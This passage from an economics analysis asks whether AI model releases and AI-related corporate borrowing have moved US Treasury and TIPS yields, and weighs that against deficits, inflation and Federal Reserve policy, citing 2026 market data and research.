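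The pattern is clearer when the releases are separated by how forecasts changed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected arrival date of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the first group, where the probability of a result this strong arising by chance was under 1 percent for the shorter window and 4 percent for the longer one.

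There are still reasons to doubt this result. More than half the releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse itself moved yields. Dropping any single date changes little, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes the result insignificant. It is also puzzling that neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved much differently around the releases than around random dates, though share prices are volatile enough to hide a modest effect.

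If θ is 2, the standard theory, taken literally, implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, the total is about 1.5 points, most of today's growth rate. Alternatively, each release could have reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. But such an outcome would make ordinary bonds and TIPS equally worthless to investors, so a change in its probability can't explain why long-term ordinary bonds gained value relative to TIPS. Something else must also have changed, possibly expected inflation.

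Theories in which AI lowers interest rates fit the direction of the move better. Yields could fall because the gains go to people who save a lot, or because bond buyers expect not to share in them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. That would make sense if investors think open models spread the gains more widely.

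Kung, Lustig and Paron's theory in The Two Cents, that growth makes government debt safer, also fits the fall in yields. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days. They estimate that investors would need to expect only about 0.01 percentage points more growth a year to cause that fall. Expected inflation and the term premium, the extra yield investors want for the risk of holding long-term bonds, also fell. However, Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of five-year insurance against a US default changed little, although five-year yields fell.

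None of these theories explains why disappointing releases don't raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest those releases were not really bad news. Metaculus forecasters still raised the probability of human-level AI before 2040 by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the better ones.

The falls in yields can't simply have added up. Thirty lasting declines of a tenth of a percentage point each would have lowered yields by three points, but ten-year TIPS yields are now well above their level at the end of 2022. Either the effect fades after some weeks or other forces have pushed yields up by much more.

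### Yields in December 2026

The ten-year Treasury yield was around 4.3 percent early in 2026 and 4.5 percent in early summer, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). By the start of October, the ten-year yield had reached 5.34 percent and the 30-year yield had reached 5.69 percent, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Both have since come down a little. The table shows yields on December 3, from the Chinese financial news service Yicai's market report *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026).

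| Maturity | Ordinary bonds | TIPS (yield above inflation) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.86% | 2.81% | 2.05 |
| 10 years | 5.07% | 2.93% | 2.14 |
| 30 years | 5.42% | 3.31% | 2.11 |

An August auction of 30-year TIPS produced a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

The cause of these yields matters as much for the debt ratio as their level. CBO projects real growth of about 1.8 percent, so the interest rate on new ten-year debt is about 1.1 points above the growth rate. If the government had refinanced all its debt at that rate, it would need a primary surplus of about 1.1 percent of GDP to hold the ratio steady. Growth will eventually make up some of the difference if yields rose because investors correctly expect an AI boom, but not if they rose because of deficits.

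### Why did yields rise?

Fear of lasting inflation is the easiest explanation to test because it would widen the gap between ordinary and TIPS yields, and that gap has not widened. Morningstar (2026) finds that the gap for 30-year bonds stayed near 2.3 percentage points for five years, so the rise in yields up to September was entirely in real rates. The gap was slightly smaller in December.

Current inflation is affecting real rates because the Federal Reserve is raising interest rates to fight it. At the start of December, investors fully expected another quarter-point increase on December 9, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). The two-year TIPS yield is almost as high as the ten-year yield, which suggests that monetary policy accounts for a good part of today's real rates. Tipswatch also attributes most of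 the 2026 rise in real yields to an inflation shock.

The larger dispute is over deficits and AI investment. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reports that real borrowing costs across major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade as governments and AI companies sold more bonds.

The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for high yields. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) compares saving and investment in different parts of the US economy. It finds that companies are borrowing much less relative to their saving than they did in the technology bubble of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is large by historical standards. In November, AI shares fell sharply on worries about data-centre permits and regulation. If AI investment had been driving yields up, yields should have fallen too,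 but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) finds that they barely moved.

The sell-off is useful evidence, but it covers only one week, and companies don't cancel half-built data centres because their shares drop. The comparison with the early 2000s shows that deficits are large, but they were already large when yields were at 4.3 percent. Deficits explain the rise in yields only if they grew unexpectedly or investors became more worried about them.

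AI borrowing has grown. The Bank of England estimated in November that the largest technology companies would more than double their AI-related bond sales in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8 percent of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. The industry as a whole, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

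The US deficit of $1.99 trillion is more than six times the technology companies' borrowing. But that borrowing rose by at least $150 billion, about as much as the $135 billion by which the deficit exceeded CBO's February projection. Comparing only the totals may therefore understate AI's role in the change in yields.

The Bank was mainly concerned that borrowing on this scale makes the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. A crash would relieve the pressure on interest rates, but the debt ratio could still rise, as in Baker's bubble case.

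Strategists at the Dutch bank ING estimate that AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly because investors expect faster growth and partly because of company borrowing. They consider inflation and deficits the main causes. A fifth of this year's rise to the October peak is about 0.2 percentage points. If yields rise by 0.56 points for each extra point of expected growth, the average Chow and colleagues found for inflation-linked bonds, that would imply about 0.4 points of extra expected growth a year. This is well within the range of most economists' forecasts for AI.

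Growth expectations can't plausibly explain all of the rise in the ten-year TIPS yield, which is up about 1.3 percentage points since the end of 2022. At the same slope between expected growth and yields, investors would have to expect annual growth to be 2.4 points higher, which is more than even PwC's optimistic forecast implies. Monetary policy and deficits probably account for most of the increase, with a smaller contribution from AI, but nobody has reliably measured how much each contributed.

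### How much can yields reveal about AI?

The gap between 10-year and 30-year TIPS yields gives a rough idea of the return lenders want in the more distant future, which is about 3.5 percent a year after inflation over the last 20 years of the 30-year bond. With ρ at 1 percent and no allowance for risk, the Ramsey rule implies expected growth of 5 percent if θ is 0.5, 2.5 percent if θ is 1, and 1.25 percent if θ is 2, so the same yield could fit either a strong boom or a slowdown.

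Yields also depend on more than expected growth. The term premium raises long-term yields, and TIPS pay a little more because they are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries. Demand for safe assets and the Treasury's buybacks lower yields. Chow and colleagues think such distortions in TIPS yields are fairly small. They may be small compared with a 30-point jump in growth, but they could easily hide a half-point change in expectations.

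In Marginal Revolution's summary of his 2026 paper, Maresca gives a more basic reason for caution. If AI can lower safe interest rates while growth soars, low yields don't prove that investors expect no boom. Investors might also consider a boom possible but unlikely, which would raise long-term yields only a little. Today's yields are strong evidence only against the idea that most investors are confident of explosive growth and expect to share in it.

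Investors may also be wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. That was in March 2026, when ten-year yields were still well below 5 percent. Someone who thinks the bond market is underestimating AI can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet may lose money for years before it pays off, and few fund managers have clients that patient. If the market is underestimating AI, yields will jump when other investors change their minds, and the government's interest bill will start to rise soon afterwards.
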